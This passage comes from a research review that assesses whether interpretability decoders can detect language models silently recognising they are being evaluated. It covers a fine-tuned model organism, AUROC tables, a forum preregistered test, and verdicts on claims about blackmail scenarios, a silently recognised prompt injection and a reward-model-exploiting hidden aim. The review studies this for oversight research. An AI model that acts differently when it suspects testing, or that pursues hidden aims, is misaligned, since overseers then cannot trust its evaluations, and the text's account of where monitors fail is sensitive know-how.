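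More training might not make the descriptions better evidence. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could detect when a hint had misled a model or when the model had made something up without saying so. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but extended training could make some auditing results worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek and colleagues found that standard training makes descriptions better at predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details.

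### Why agreement between decoders is weak confirmation

Gurnee and colleagues compared their J-lens score, based on "fictional" and "simulation", with the NLA's judgements at about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. The NLA had flagged 198 of them. The J-lens score distinguished these from 594 unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

That is substantial agreement, but flagged positions are so rare that the scores would still produce many false alarms. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the unflagged positions would catch about 44% of the flagged ones. Across all 94,000 positions, it would give about 86 correct flags and 4,700 false ones.

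The two methods also share sources of error. Both read the same model's activations and were developed to express them in words. If a prompt looks like an exam, or the model is about to mention a test, both may detect that content. Nanda expects their results to be correlated because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, but thinks their agreement is still some evidence for each.

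Šekrst and Geld compare NLA descriptions to a model's written reasoning. In both cases, training produces words that accompany a process but may not describe it. A second decoder can confirm that an activation contains something related to tests, but that doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

Another weakness of using the J-lens score alone is that it was higher than in ordinary Claude.ai conversations in only 10 of 16 evaluations. Gurnee and colleagues also found that an automated auditor with the J-lens did about as well as one with an NLA on a claim about evaluation awareness. But the correct answers in that comparison came from the earlier NLA study, so the result again measures agreement between the two tools.

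### A model that marks the tests it recognises

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, provides labels that don't come from a decoder. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing X100, a fictional family of models that print the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained the model on reasoning from which another model had removed any discussion of tests or the symbol. The finished model prints § but rarely writes about being tested.

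How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers when the system prompt only identified the model as an X100. When the prompt also said this was an evaluation, the rate rose to 94%. On every dataset tested this way, saying it was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1%.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They fitted the J-lens on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what § meant, and averaged its scores over layers fixed in advance. They tested several groups of tokens, including Anthropic's "fictional" and "simulation", with the scores for 100 control words subtracted. Another test compared a long list of evaluation words, such as "benchmark", "graded" and "fake", with a list of deployment words, such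 as "customer", "production" and "real".

The table shows the AUROC just before the model began reasoning. The researchers trained the probe on cases where the original model openly mentioned being tested. They asked the activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

| Prompts | J-lens, Anthropic's words | J-lens, longer lists | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
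| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Anthropic's two words did barely better than chance, perhaps partly because they suit a staged story better than an exam question. The longer lists did better, but 0.717 is probably optimistic because they were the best of 22 J-lens scores and this position was the best of 11. The same score was close to chance (0.42 to 0.57) a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning.

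A text-only control is even less favourable on BBH, where prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make". That word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, far better than the J-lens. As a control for the probes, the researchers also tried 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. The 95th percentile of these directions' results at this position was 0.692, above the best probe's median of 0.661.

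These results count against using the current tools to detect silent awareness in single conversations, but they don't settle what happened in the blackmail test. The symbol mostly responds to exam-like questions rather than to suspicion about a user's motives. In simulated workplace dilemmas that included blackmail scenarios, it appeared in only 0.2% of answers, and in 0.4% when the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated. The symbol is also a trained response, so its absence doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise a test. The study covers only one model.

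### A pre-registered test with silent hints

A commenter on Nanda's review reports a similar test for another kind of hidden behaviour. Some prompts contained a hint, and the model had been trained so that it could follow the hint without saying so. The commenter preregistered the analysis and used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect these cases. On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746, and a baseline that only counted words in the text, giving more weight to distinctive ones, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set for calling the lens better.

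The commenter tested the lens on similar prompts without hints, giving them the labels from the hinted prompts. The lens scored 0.591, with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. Because that interval is entirely above the chance level of 0.5, something other than the hint may have contributed a little to the main result. The commenter, however, describes the score as chance and concludes that the lens didn't produce false signs of concealment.

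The advance registration makes this result more credible than an example found by scanning, but the result deserves limited weight because it comes from a forum comment about one small model and one trained behaviour. It is consistent with the larger study's finding that a text-only baseline can account for much of what a detector appears to find.

### Verdicts

Nanda would treat a J-lens sign that a model is silently aware of being tested as moderate evidence that it is. That seems reasonable when the sign appears during a known evaluation and at a position chosen in advance. Some of the individual claims have more support than others.

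| Claim | Verdict | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 represents the blackmail scenario as artificial | Well supported, but usually not hidden, because the model says so | Compare readouts within responses that do and don't mention a test |
| This recognition helps to prevent blackmail | Plausible, but blocked words may explain part of the effect | Repeat the edit with identical written reasoning |
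| Opus 4.5 silently recognised a prompt injection | A good hypothesis from a single case | Suppress "injection" and see whether the model discusses the results |
| The model trained to exploit reward models represents that subject on unrelated prompts | Well supported | Repeat with new prompts and words chosen in advance |
| That readout represents its hidden aim | Unproven | Compare with a model that only read about the biases |
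| Opus 4.6 sometimes recognises tests without saying so | Likely across groups of transcripts, but uncertain for any one of them | Compare NLA results with a decoder that sees only the text |
| Current decoders can reliably detect silent test awareness in one conversation | Not supported | Test on several models with known labels and text-only baselines |
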